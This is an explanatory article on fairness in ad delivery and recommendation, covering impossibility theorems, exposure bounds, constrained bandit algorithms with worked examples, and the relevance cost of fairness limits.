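exposure × click rate = share who would click × share of those people reached,

because both sides give the fraction of the group that sees the ad and clicks. For men, 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.05 × 0.80. If statistical parity and predictive parity both hold, the left side is the same for men and women. Equality of opportunity then requires the share who would click, called the base rate, to be the same too. So the three rules can hold together only if men and women are equally likely to want the ad, or if nobody who would click ever sees it. Better prediction does not help. A perfect system would show the ad to exactly the 50 men and 30 women who want it, which violates statistical parity.

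The best-known impossibility result concerns predictions, which come before any decision about what to show. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three conditions can all hold for two groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. The first is calibration, which means that among users with a predicted click probability of 5%, for example, 5% of the men and 5% of the women would click. The other two are that men and women who would click have the same average score, and that men and women who would not click have the same average score.

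The core of the argument is short. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members who would click, and *y* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *b*, so

*bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*, and therefore *y* / (1 − *x*) = *b* / (1 − *b*).

If *x* and *y* are the same for men and women, *b* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the three conditions hold approximately, either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. When only a few percent of people click on an ad, prediction is far from perfect. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar conclusion about the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. If reoffending rates differ between groups, a score with predictive parity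 must have unequal rates of false positives or false negatives.

These results apply when groups respond differently, but not every skew has that cause. Baumann and colleagues simulated ad delivery to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. When the two groups had the same click probabilities and differed only in what rival ads were worth, enforcing any one rule satisfied all the others. When women were less likely to click, enforcing statistical parity pushed the click rates of men and women apart, while enforcing predictive parity or equality of opportunity had little effect on the other measures. A platform therefore has to choose between the rules when a skew reflects different responses, but not when it comes purely from competition between advertisers. The rules also differ in what they cost the platform, and people disagree about whether equal exposure is the right aim when interests differ.

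The three fairness criteria require different data. Statistical parity requires only a count of who saw the ad, and predictive parity also requires their clicks. Equality of opportunity requires an estimate of how many people who never saw the ad would have clicked, which in practice means showing it to some people at random.

### Similar people, similar content

Fairness can also be defined without user groups. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) applies this to ads with the example of Alice and Bob, who have similar qualifications but belong to different ethnic groups. Employer A values Alice slightly more than Bob, and employer B values Bob slightly more than Alice. In a highest-bid-wins auction, Alice may see only A's ad and Bob only B's.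 If B's job is much better, Alice is much worse off because of a trivial difference in bids.

Chawla and Jagadeesan call two users similar if every advertiser's values for them differ by at most a factor λ. For each ad, the probabilities that the two users see it may then differ by at most *f*(λ), where *f* is a function that the regulator or platform chooses. An auction that always picks the highest bid breaks any meaningful limit of this kind, but one that shows each ad in proportion to its value satisfies the limit with

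*f*(λ) = (λ − 1) / (λ + 1).

If the values differ by at most 10%, exposure can differ by at most 4.8 percentage points. In the earlier job-ad example, λ is 1.25 if both advertisers pay the same per click, so the limit is 11.1 points, about twice the skew that proportional selection produced.

This kind of fairness does not guarantee statistical parity. If every employer values women half as much as men, the definition permits a large gap in exposure, because it takes the advertisers' values as given. Chawla and Jagadeesan deliberately leave it to an auditor to check whether the bids are fair, so the auction only has to avoid adding unfairness of its own. But platforms usually factor predicted click rates into a bid's value too, and these predictions can be skewed even when the advertisers' bids are not. Statistical parity does not guarantee individual fairness either. If half the women always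 see an ad and half never do, two nearly identical women may get opposite treatment.

### Turning a fairness measure into bounds

A law or company policy may state its goal as a maximum difference or a minimum ratio, while the limits of Celis and colleagues take a lower and an upper bound. The translation is simple when the same bounds apply to every user group. If men and women both see a content group at a rate between ℓ and *u*, then

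risk difference ≤ *u* − ℓ, and lower rate / higher rate ≥ ℓ / *u*.

Bounds of 25% and 75% allow a risk difference of up to 50 percentage points and a ratio as low as one-third, though the actual skew may be smaller.

Very different bounds can allow the same risk difference. Limits of 40% and 60% allow a difference of 20 points, as do limits of zero and 20%. But the first pair guarantees a ratio of at least two-thirds, while the second lets men see an ad on a fifth of their page views even if women never see it. A ratio is the better measure for rare content, and any one kind of ad is usually a small part of what a person sees. If a job ad appears on at most 2% of page views, the risk difference cannot exceed two points even if no woman ever sees the ad.

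Bounds can also imply other bounds, because a user's probabilities must add up to 1. If *g* content groups do not overlap and share an upper bound *u*, each group must fill at least 1 − (*g* − 1)*u* of page views, or zero if that is negative. With three groups, an upper bound of 40% implies a lower bound of 20%, so the risk difference is at most 20 percentage points. A lower bound of 20% alone implies an upper bound of 60%, which allows a risk difference of up to 40 points.

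The four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule, is harder to translate. Celis and colleagues apply it to content instead of people. In their version, the probability that a user sees a content group must be at least 80% of the probability that she sees anything else:

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 0.8, which gives *p* ≥ 0.8 / 1.8 = 4/9.

They therefore set ℓ = 4/9, or about 44%. This compares high-paid job ads with all other content on one person's page, whereas the employment rule compares women with men.

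With exactly two content groups, the two versions agree. If each content group must be shown at least 4/9 of the time, neither can be shown more than 5/9 of the time, so the ratio between the rates at which any two user groups see the same content is at least (4/9) / (5/9) = 0.8. If the floor applies to only one content group, the guarantee is weaker, since men could see that group all the time and women 4/9 of the time, a ratio of 0.44.

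With three content groups, the translated rule cannot hold for all of them, because 3 × 4/9 is more than 1. All *g* groups can meet an *x*% version only if *x* is at most 100 / (*g* − 1), which is 50 for three groups and about 17 for seven. A regulator who wants a four-fifths ratio between men and women can instead choose bounds with ℓ / *u* = 0.8, such as a floor of 30% and a ceiling of 37.5% for three content groups.

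## How can a system that learns from clicks be kept within exposure limits?

Once someone has chosen the exposure limits, the system has to keep to them on every page view, including the early ones, when it knows little about what users like. An ordinary bandit algorithm picks an item directly, while the method of Celis and colleagues first chooses a set of probabilities for all the items that satisfies the limits, then uses those probabilities to draw one item at random.

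### One page view by hand

Suppose a site has four items. For a certain type of user, the items in content group A have click probabilities of 0.8 (A1) and 0.6 (A2), and those in content group B have 0.5 (B1) and 0.3 (B2). Real click rates are far lower, but these numbers make the arithmetic easier. Group B must fill at least 25% of page views. If the system knew the click probabilities, it would choose the probabilities of showing the four items to maximize

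0.8*p*₁ + 0.6*p*₂ + 0.5*p*₃ + 0.3*p*₄, subject to *p*₃ + *p*₄ ≥ 0.25,

where each *p* is at least zero and all four add up to 1. This is a linear program, meaning that both the goal and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers solve such problems quickly.

The allowed combinations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Without the limit on group B, it would be a tetrahedron with one item at each corner. The limit cuts off the two group A corners and leaves a solid with six corners. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner, so comparing these six is enough.

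| Corner of the polytope | Expected clicks per page view |
|---|---|
| 75% A1, 25% B1 | 0.725 |
| 75% A1, 25% B2 | 0.675 |
| 75% A2, 25% B1 | 0.575 |
| 75% A2, 25% B2 | 0.525 |
| 100% B1 | 0.500 |
| 100% B2 | 0.300 |

The linear program's best allowed mix earns 0.725, compared with 0.8 without limits. A cruder system could personalize as before and fill group B's quarter with random items from that group, earning 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70. The limits reduce earnings by 9.4% with the linear program and 12.5% with the cruder system, because the linear program also optimizes the choice of items within group B.

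With many items, the polytope can have an enormous number of corners, but the system doesn't need to list them. If the content groups do not overlap, it can first give each group's best item a probability equal to the group's lower bound. It then gives the remaining probability to the best item overall until that item's group reaches its upper bound, then to the best item in the other groups, and so on. The computation grows in proportion to the number of items.

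A similar shortcut works for nested groups, where any two groups are either separate or one contains the other. Suppose news must fill at least 40% of page views, with at least 15% each for liberal and conservative news. The best sports story has a click probability of 0.7, the best liberal article 0.6 and the best conservative article 0.4. The system starts with the smallest groups and gives each of the two news articles 15% of page views. News still needs another 10%, which goes to the liberal article because it has the higher click probability. The other 60% goes to the sports story, for an expected click rate of 0.63. Groups that overlap in other ways require a general solver.

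### Constrained ε-greedy

In practice the system has to learn the click probabilities. The faster of the two algorithms by Celis and colleagues, Constrained ε-Greedy, adapts the simple bandit method that explores on a small fraction of page views. On page view number *t*, it does the following:

1. It sets the exploration rate ε, which is 1 at the start and later falls in proportion to 1/*t*.
2. It solves the linear program, using each item's average response so far in place of the true click probability.
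3. With probability 1 − ε, it draws an item from the solution. With probability ε, it draws from a fixed mix that lies strictly inside the limits and gives every item some chance.
4. It records whether the user clicked and updates that item's average.

Both mixes satisfy the limits, and so does any blend of them, because the allowed mixes form a convex polytope. The limits therefore hold during exploration too. Completely random exploration could break them. If the limits allowed group B at most 40% of page views but half the items belonged to it, random exploration would show group B 50% of the time.

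The system goes wrong when its estimates make the wrong corner look best. How easily this happens depends on the gap γ, the difference in expected clicks between the best corner and the second best. (It has nothing to do with the γ in the floor proposed by Borgs and colleagues.) In the four-item example, γ is 0.725 − 0.675 = 0.05. The proof shows that the system finds the right corner once every item's estimate is within γ/2 of the truth, and that exploration soon makes larger errors rare. The expected regret after *T* page views is at most of order

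log *T* / (ηγ²),

where η measures how far inside the limits the exploration mix lies. Since each item gets at least η of that mix, η cannot exceed 1/*k* when there are *k* items, so the bound grows with the number of items. It grows slowly with traffic, merely doubling between a thousand page views and a million.

The limits themselves can shrink the gap. In the example, γ would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 without them, but it falls to 0.05 because choosing the wrong item from group B affects only a quarter of page views. The bound is then too pessimistic, suggesting that learning is at least 16 times harder. The system only has to rank the items correctly, and estimates within 0.1 of the truth are enough for that. The proof requires estimates within 0.025 because it covers the worst case, in which the two competing mixes have no items in common.

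The exploration schedule in the theorem is cautious for the same reason. It sets ε to 4/(ηγ²*t*), capped at 1. If the exploration mix shows the four items equally often, η is 0.125, and the system would only explore for the first 12,800 page views. During that time, it would get about 2,240 fewer clicks than the best allowed mix. The operator would also need to know γ, or a lower bound on it, in advance, but γ depends on click probabilities that the system has yet to learn.

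In their experiments, Celis and colleagues used a rate of 10/*t*, which means the system does nothing but explore for the first ten page views. The theorem requires at least 128 such page views for the eight items in their first experiment, regardless of the gap. The bound therefore does not apply to the version that produced the good results below.

### L₁-OFUL

The other algorithm, L₁-OFUL, explores by using optimistic estimates. It keeps a best estimate of the click probabilities and a region around it that very likely contains the true values. The region is narrow for mixes the system has used often and wide for others. On each page view, the algorithm values each allowed mix at the click probabilities in the region that are most favorable for that mix, then chooses the one with the highest value.

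Suppose the system has rarely shown B2, so its click probability could plausibly be as high as 0.7. At 0.7, a mix of 75% A1 and 25% B2 would have an average click probability of 0.775, compared with 0.725 if B1 took B2's place. The system tries the mix with B2, gets fewer clicks on B2 than a probability of 0.7 would produce, and returns to B1.

The usual region is an ellipsoid, which makes finding the most optimistic mix an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Celis and colleagues use a somewhat larger region shaped like a diamond, with 2*k* corners. One of those corners always gives the most optimistic value, so the system can solve one linear program per corner and take the best answer. Dani, Hayes and Kakade had used the same device in 2008, and L₁-OFUL improves on their regret bound by a factor of about log *T*. Its bound is of order

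(*k*/γ) × (log² *T* + *k* log *T* + *k*² log log *T*).

L₁-OFUL has the better regret bound when the gap γ is very small, because its bound contains 1/γ instead of 1/γ². But its bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of items, while the bound for Constrained ε-Greedy can grow linearly. A news site with dozens of articles would therefore probably do better with Constrained ε-Greedy, the simpler algorithm, even though Celis and colleagues describe L₁-OFUL as the one with better regret.

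L₁-OFUL also discards useful information. If it uses a mix of 75% A1 and 25% B1 and the user clicks on B1, it records that the mix earned a click but not which item did. *Diversity-Preserving K-Armed Bandits, Revisited* (2020) presents another optimistic algorithm that uses the problem's structure. Its regret stops growing if the best allowed mix gives every item some probability, because following that mix then provides data on every item.

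The earlier job-ad example meets this condition. With two ads and limits of 25% and 75%, the system shows women the high-paid ad on a quarter of page views even when it predicts fewer clicks, so the click data would reveal an error in that prediction. The four-item example does not meet the condition because the best mix never shows A2 or B2.

### What fair regret leaves out

These bounds all apply to what Celis and colleagues call fair regret, which compares the system with the best policy within the exposure limits. This measure therefore excludes any reward lost because of the limits themselves.

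In the four-item example, the best unrestricted policy would get 8,000 clicks over 10,000 page views, and the best policy within the exposure limits would get 7,250. If the system gets 7,150, it falls 850 clicks short of the unrestricted policy. The exposure limits account for 750 of those clicks, and the other 100, its fair regret, are lost while the system learns.

A small bound on fair regret therefore doesn't rule out limits that halve the number of clicks. Very strict limits can even lower fair regret. If they allow only one mix, fair regret is zero because the system has nothing to learn.

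### Tests on simulated and real preferences

Celis and colleagues first tested both algorithms on simulated data. Each of two content groups had four items, with average rewards of 0.28, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.82. They subtracted 0.1 from the average reward of every item in the group the user liked less, and required each group to fill at least a share ℓ of page views. For each setting, they ran 100 simulations of 1,000 page views.

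Both algorithms came very close to the best allowed policy. They earned about ℓ/10 less per page view than the same kind of system without limits, as expected when each forced showing lowers earnings by 0.1. At ℓ = 25%, the best allowed policy earns 0.795, 3% less than the 0.82 possible without limits. Filling the less-liked group's quarter with random items from that group would earn about 0.73, a loss of 11%.

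The paper reports that the 80% rule, which it translates into a floor of 4/9, reduces revenue by less than 5%. But a floor of 4/9 lowers the reward by 0.044 per page view, which is 5.4% of the 0.82 reward, so the reported figure is probably the absolute drop in reward rather than a percentage of it.

The second test used the YOW dataset, which records what 24 paid volunteers read over four weeks and how they rated it. Celis and colleagues sorted the volunteers' own labels into seven content groups (science, entertainment, business, world, politics, sports and USA). They kept only articles that fit exactly one group and volunteers with at least 100 of those articles, which left 3,403 articles and 21 volunteers. The simulated site offered 81 items, the average number of different articles read in a day. The groups ranged from 26 items in science to 3 in sports. An item's reward depended on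 its average rating and on how much of the volunteer's reading came from its group.

Under this assumption, an article from a category the user never read was worth nothing to that user, however good it was. Celis and colleagues call the assumption pessimistic, and it probably is. The original study had used a recommender to suggest articles, so some readers may have ignored sports because they saw little of it. Only 14% of users took at least 5% of their reading from sports, compared with 90% for science.

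Capping the risk difference at 1 − *x* reportedly reduced revenue by roughly 20*x*%, for *x* below one-half. A cap of 75 percentage points would therefore reduce revenue by about 5%, and a cap of 50 points by about 10%. When no risk difference was allowed, the best permitted policy still earned more than half of the unrestricted reward. At such strict limits, though, neither algorithm did much better than choosing randomly among the permitted options.

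The main test used only upper bounds, so these numbers are less encouraging than they look. If no content group may exceed 50% of page views, the risk difference is at most 50 points, but a user can still see only her two favorite groups. The losses of up to 10% therefore come from showing people their second-favorite group rather than content they never read.

Lower bounds would give the same risk difference only if each of the seven groups had to fill at least 1/14 of page views, or about 7%. At least 43% of what a user saw would then come from outside her favorite group. Celis and colleagues confirm that lower bounds earned less than upper bounds with the same risk difference, unless the limits were tight.

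Constrained ε-Greedy did better than L₁-OFUL in most of the tests with exposure limits, as the bounds suggest it would with 81 items. It was also 48 times faster, taking 3.9 seconds for 2,000 page views compared with 187.7 seconds. It solves one linear program per page view, while L₁-OFUL solves 162. At those speeds, Constrained ε-Greedy would take about two and a half hours to process the 4.7 million events in one day of Yahoo's random traffic, and L₁-OFUL would take about five days.

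*Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), a later version of this work, applied the method to a curated set of liberal and conservative online news articles and to MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. It again found that the limits could control polarization at some loss of revenue. In this version the user, rather than a company or regulator, sets the limits.

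*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) had already presented a prototype of this kind, a news search engine that displays an ordinary personalized feed beside a balanced one. It labels articles as liberal or conservative using media-bias ratings from the company AllSides, and counts each click as a vote for more articles of that type. By default, each side gets between 20% and 80% of the balanced feed, and users can change these limits with sliders.

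If a new user clicks only on liberal articles, the ordinary feed can become entirely liberal, while the balanced feed stays at or below 80% liberal. But a reader who wants no opposing news can presumably move the slider to zero. Kapoor and colleagues recognize that asking users for limits may not always be practical or desirable, and they leave open how else to set them.

None of these experiments measured how real people react to a balanced feed. The simulations assume that a user's interest in an item does not depend on what she has seen before. A user who gets bored with politics after ten articles would lose less from the limits than the simulations predict, and the platform would lose more if a user left the site because of unwanted content.

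### What the limits guarantee

The system keeps to the limits even if its estimates are wrong, because the linear program can only output allowed mixes. A platform could therefore take its estimates from any model, including a large neural network, though the regret bounds would no longer apply. The limits do depend on correct labels. If a site labels a conservative article as liberal, the article will count toward the liberal share.

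The guarantee also applies only to the probability of showing each group's content, so what a user sees can still fall outside the limits. If a million people each see ten items under a 25% floor for group B, about 56,000 of them would see nothing from that group.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, mention several bandit methods that limit the actual number of times items are shown, for example by requiring each item to appear in at least a fixed fraction of rounds. These methods guarantee that the items are shown, but not that any particular user sees them. To guarantee exposure for each user, a platform could reserve every fourth position in that user's feed for group B.

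The number of user types is a more practical difficulty. The algorithms of Celis and colleagues learn separately for each type, so a site that distinguishes people by ten yes-or-no traits has up to 1,024 learning problems to solve.

In *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, Ling and Ziani (2026) studied this problem for a recommender meant to serve every user group well, without exposure limits. They compared a separate learner for each combination of traits with two methods that pool data from everyone who shares a trait. In simulations based on ratings of books and board games, pooling tended to work better when people's tastes followed from their individual traits, while separate learners did better when people in the same group but with different combinations of traits had different tastes.

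Ignoring the traits is not a good solution. Ling and Ziani give an example in which two-thirds of users value only one item and the other third value only another. A system with no information about the current user can do no better than always show the majority's item. This avoids skew between user groups because nothing is personalized, but it loses a third of the attainable value, however long the system learns.

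### Limits that depend on what other users see

Borgs and colleagues set a floor on each user's exposure to a content group, equal to a fixed fraction of the average over all users. A system cannot apply this rule to one user at a time, because changing one person's mix changes everyone else's floor. Their algorithm keeps separate estimates for every user but chooses all the mixes together in each round. With 18 categories and a million users, that means choosing 18 million probabilities at once.

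They measure regret as a total over *n* users, each of whom sees one item per round. It is of order *n*√(*kT*), apart from logarithmic factors, where *k* is now the number of content groups and *T* the number of rounds. If the fraction is 1, everyone must see the same mix and regret falls to order √(*nkT*), which is 100 times less for 10,000 users. The bounds grow with the square root of *T* because they also cover cases where the gap between the best policies is arbitrarily small. Borgs and colleagues proved nearly matching lower bounds, so no algorithm could do much better.

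Regret falls under the strictest rule partly because every user's click then provides information about the same decision. But this regret, like fair regret in general, is measured against the best policy within the limits, which gets worse as the rule gets stricter.

Borgs and colleagues also considered penalizing the platform for falling short of the floor instead of forbidding it. They calculated the best policies for 58 MovieLens users, treating each user's average rating of a genre as the reward for showing it. In a test with only romance and thriller fans, the strictest floor had its full effect only when the penalty rate exceeded about 0.2. Below that, the platform got a higher net reward by accepting some of the penalty and continuing to personalize.

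If the auditor bases the penalty on a record of what people actually saw, the platform's best policy may change over time. For example, the platform could personalize heavily at first and make up the shortfall later. Borgs and colleagues show that a simpler algorithm, which treats the penalty as if it applied in every round, still has regret of about the same order.

They describe the loss in these tests as minor, even with all 18 genres. However, the film ratings come from people who mostly chose what to watch, so a thriller fan's ratings of the few romances she picked probably overstate how much she would enjoy others. The YOW test, by contrast, counts unread categories as worthless. The actual loss from showing people unfamiliar content could be anywhere in between.

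### Fairness to the items

In 2016, Matthew Joseph and three colleagues proposed a rule that protects the items instead of the users. An algorithm may favor one item over another only when it is reasonably confident that the item is better, so it must give two items it cannot yet tell apart the same chance of being selected.

This slows learning. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves that regret is at least of order log² *T* under a strict version of the rule, compared with a lower bound of order log *T* without it. At a million page views, the extra factor of log *T* is about 14, ignoring constants. The extra regret arises because the system has to keep dividing page views equally between items it already suspects differ in quality.

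In the four-item example, a system that follows the rule would show all four items equally at first, drop the weaker ones as it gathered evidence, and eventually show only A1.

The rule can also conflict with exposure limits. The best mix the limits allow shows B1, with a click probability of 0.5, on a quarter of page views and never shows A2, which has 0.6. To satisfy both the rule and the limits, the system has to show A2 at least as often as B1. One of the best mixes that does this is 50% A1, 25% A2 and 25% B1, which lowers the average click probability from 0.725 to 0.675. A platform that owes fairness to both job seekers and the employers who advertise to them would have to decide whether satisfying both is worth this further loss of clicks.

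Wang and colleagues proposed a rule in 2021 that gives items exposure in proportion to their merit, which is less severe on weaker items. If merit is the click probability, A1 gets 36% of page views, A2 27%, B1 23% and B2 14%. Group B then gets 36% in total, well above its floor, but the expected reward falls to 0.61.

### Similar treatment for similar users

Xue and colleagues take up the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. They describe each user by *d* numbers between 0 and 1 and consider a choice between two items. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a user with description *x* sees the first item, the rule for any two users is

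|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

With *L* = 2, two users who are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 20 percentage points in how likely they are to see a particular job ad.

Maximizing clicks breaks this rule wherever the better ad changes, because users just on either side of that boundary always see different ads. A system that follows the rule has to shift gradually from one ad to the other. The loss of relevance shrinks quickly as *L* grows and the rule loosens. Once *L* is fairly large, doubling it cuts the loss to about a quarter.

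One of the algorithms Xue and colleagues propose uses the same diamond-shaped region as L₁-OFUL, so it can also find the most optimistic policy by solving linear programs. But learning is much harder under this rule. If *d* is at least 4, regret grows as *T* to the power (*d* − 2)/(*d* − 1), and they prove that no algorithm can do better, ignoring logarithmic factors, when distances are measured by adding up the differences.

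Yahoo's system described each reader by their closeness to five clusters of users. With *d* = 5, regret would be of order *T*^(3/4) with the rule and √*T* without it. For a million page views, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 compared with 1,000.

The extra regret arises because the best gradual transition depends on how many users are on each side of the boundary at each point along it, and the system has to learn these numbers as well as what people click on. The limits of Celis and colleagues avoid this problem because they allow each type of user the same range of mixes, regardless of how many other users there are or what those users see.

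## What determines how much relevance the limits cost?

Even a system that has finished learning usually gets fewer clicks with exposure limits than without them. The price of fairness is this loss as a share of the best result without limits. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) traces the measure to a 2011 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis. The same rule can reduce clicks by a fifth on one site and not at all on another, depending mainly on how much tastes differ between user groups.

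### An example with job ads

Suppose men and women each account for half of a site's page views, and the site has one ad slot. The click rates in this example are invented.

| | High-paid job ads | Other ads |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 4% |
| Women | 3% | 4% |

Without limits, men see only job ads and women see only other ads, so the average click rate is 5%. Let *p*ₘ and *p*ᵥ be the shares of men's and women's page views that show a job ad. Replacing another ad with a job ad gains 2 percentage points on a man's page view and loses 1 point on a woman's. The average click rate, in percent, is therefore

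4 + *p*ₘ − 0.5*p*ᵥ.

If exposure must be equal, both shares have the same value *p* and the average is (4 + 0.5*p*)%. It is highest at *p* = 1, so the solution that loses the least relevance is to show job ads to women too. The average falls by 0.5 points, or 10%, to 4.5%.

Now suppose women click on job ads only 1% of the time. The average under equal exposure becomes 4 − 0.5*p*, which is highest at *p* = 0. The smallest loss therefore comes from showing job ads to nobody, which lowers the average by 1 point, or 20%. This is a case of leveling down, since women gain nothing from the equality. Requiring job ads to fill half of each group's page views would prevent this, but would raise the loss to 1.25 points, or 25%.

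| Women's click rate on job ads | Cheapest equal exposure | Loss with equal exposure | Loss with a half share for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Everyone sees job ads | 0% | 10% |
| 3% | Everyone sees job ads | 10% | 15% |
| 2% | Any common level | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | Nobody sees job ads | 20% | 25% |

The loss from equal exposure grows as women's interest in job ads falls, until changing what men see loses less relevance. After that, the loss stops growing because it depends on the weaker of the two preferences (here, men's 2 points). With a required share, the loss keeps growing because the platform must show women the ads however little they like them.

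Group size matters as well, because changing what a small group sees has little effect on the site's average click rate, even when its members lose a lot. If women account for only 20% of page views and click on job ads 1% of the time, showing them job ads lowers the average by 0.6 points, while taking the ads away from men lowers it by 1.6. The platform therefore shows everyone job ads, even though women dislike them more than men like them.

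These figures are based on the assumption that all high-paid job ads are equally attractive. But limits on content groups, like those of Celis and colleagues, let the platform choose freely within each group. If women click on most of these ads 3% of the time but on one of them 3.8% of the time, the platform can show them that one, and the loss from equal exposure falls from 10% to 2%. Requiring equal exposure for each individual ad would undo this reduction.

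The size of a minimum share also limits how many clicks a platform can lose. If a platform reserves 2% of page views for some kind of content and leaves the rest alone, it loses at most about 2% of its clicks, even if nobody clicks on the reserved content. This assumes that unwanted content doesn't make users leave. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a video platform that reserves 2% of exposures for a system that finds viewers for new uploads.

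### What one more point of equality costs

Most rules would allow some skew. Suppose women's click rate on job ads is 3% again and the difference *p*ₘ − *p*ᵥ may not exceed *d*. The platform keeps showing men nothing but job ads and raises the share of job ads shown to women to 1 − *d*, so the average click rate is (4.5 + 0.5*d*)%. Each percentage point cut from the cap lowers that average by 0.005 percentage points, or five clicks per 100,000 page views. The loss is proportional to the reduction in skew, much as it was in the YOW test.

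The factor 0.5 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best attainable result changes as the limit moves. A regulator or platform can use it to measure directly how much a slightly stricter rule would reduce that result. If the multiplier is zero, tightening the limit has no effect at the margin.

Many recommenders use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. According to *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (2025), they commonly maximize accuracy plus a coefficient λ times a fairness score. The paper compares this to a tax on content groups that is passed on to users as less accurate recommendations.

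In the job-ad example, a penalty proportional to the skew would be a poor way to get partial equality. If a skew of 100% carries a penalty of λ points, any λ below 0.5 leaves the skew untouched and any λ slightly above 0.5 eliminates it. A cap can hold the skew at 30 points, but no value of this penalty reliably does, again because the average click rate is linear in exposure.

### Why limits on group averages start almost free

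Tastes vary among women and among men. Some women only slightly prefer other ads to job ads. If the limit applies only to each user group's average exposure, the platform can show job ads to those women first and lose almost no relevance.

Suppose women's preference for the other ads varies evenly from 0 to 2 points, and men's preference for job ads varies evenly from 0 to 4. The averages are still 1 and 2 points, and the average click rate without limits is still 5%. To reduce the skew, the platform now changes what it shows to everyone whose preference is weaker than some cutoff. If it moves a fraction *w* of women and a fraction *m* of men, the loss is

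0.5*w*² + *m*² points.

For a total reduction of *x* = *w* + *m*, choosing *w* = 2*x*/3 and *m* = *x*/3 loses the fewest points, *x*²/3.

| Reduction in skew | Loss if everyone in a user group has the same tastes | Loss if tastes vary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| 25 points | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 points | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 points | 10.0% | 6.7% |

For the first 10 points of reduction, the platform loses about a fifteenth as much relevance as it does when tastes are uniform. The multiplier starts at zero and rises with each further reduction, because the platform has to move people with increasingly strong preferences. But the loss is only this small if the platform can tell which users are close to indifferent. A platform that knew only its users' gender would lose as much relevance as it does when tastes are uniform.

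A limit that protects each person reduces relevance more than one that applies on average, because the platform has less choice over who sees the content. If job ads must fill at least 25% of women's page views on average, the platform can show them to the quarter of women who mind least, which reduces relevance by 0.6%. The loss rises to 2.5% if the ads must fill 25% of every woman's page views.

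The general result comes from *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of exposure, contact from another user's AI agent on a dating platform. The paper uses a survey of 2,499 users to estimate how likely each person was to welcome that contact. It proves that the marginal cost of equalizing contact rates between two groups is proportional to the gap between the people at the groups' cutoffs, not the gap between the groups' averages. Without limits, both groups have the same cutoff, so the marginal cost starts at zero.

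Women were less receptive than men by 0.30 standard deviations on average. When the simulated platform contacted the most receptive 10% of all users, it contacted women at 54% of men's rate, and equalizing the rates reduced the number of welcome contacts by 2.3%. When it contacted half of all users, women's rate was 80% of men's and the loss was only 0.2%. The gap and the loss were both larger at the 10% level because the platform had to be more selective, and men and women differ more among the most receptive users. Although the total loss is small, equal contact rates at the 10% level would give women 1.7 times as many unwanted contacts per person as men.

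### Limits that protect items

Greenwood and colleagues study limits that instead guarantee each item some exposure, no matter who sees it, since on many sites a few items get most of the recommendations. They score each item by dividing its expected clicks by the clicks it would get if everyone saw it. They then find the highest minimum score that all items can reach at once, and require every item to reach a given fraction of that minimum. They define the price of fairness as the loss to the worst-off user, relative to what that user would get from her favorite item.

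Their main theorem covers two types of users who rank the items in opposite orders. The price of fairness is lowest when the population is split evenly between the two types, and it rises as one type comes to dominate. Under an even split, many users want each item, so the system can give the items exposure without disappointing anyone. If everyone wants the same item, showing any other item gives a user something less relevant.

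The pattern reverses when user groups must get equal exposure. Suppose there are two items, and every user clicks on her favorite 6% of the time and on the other 4% of the time. The table compares the average loss under the strictest item limits with the loss when both types of users must see the same mix.

| Share of users who prefer item 1 | Loss from protecting items | Loss from equal exposure across user types |
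|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 16.7% | 0% |

(With a 75% share, users who prefer item 1 lose 10.9% under the item limits, which is the price as Greenwood and colleagues define it.) Protecting items reduces relevance little when users have diverse tastes, and so does requiring equal exposure across user groups when the groups want the same things. Both limits can have little effect on the same site if tastes vary widely within each user group but not between groups. For example, if half the men and half the women prefer each item, giving everyone their favorite satisfies both kinds of limit.

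"Free" item fairness is therefore not evidence that equal exposure between men and women causes no loss. Greenwood and colleagues' theorem does not cover user groups such as men and women, and neither do most papers that measure the losses from exposure limits.

To see how much relevance users might lose in practice, they built a recommender for computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv. It estimated an author's interest in a new paper by comparing its text with the author's earlier papers. Without limits, more than 47% of the new papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being recommended to any user. The researchers then drew samples of 200 papers and about 500 authors and tightened the item limits in 50 steps. The worst-off author lost little relevance up to about 90% of the strongest possible guarantee, but the loss rose steeply beyond that point. The loss was also larger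 in groups of authors with similar interests, as the theorem predicts.

The recommender showed each user one paper. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested longer lists, using film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data. Item limits barely reduced relevance when each user got one recommendation, but the strictest limits reduced average relevance by 15–25% when each user got ten. A system that fills only one slot per user can usually find a few users for whom an obscure item is close to the best match. With ten slots per user, the guarantee covers ten times as many recommendations, and the system runs out of interested users.

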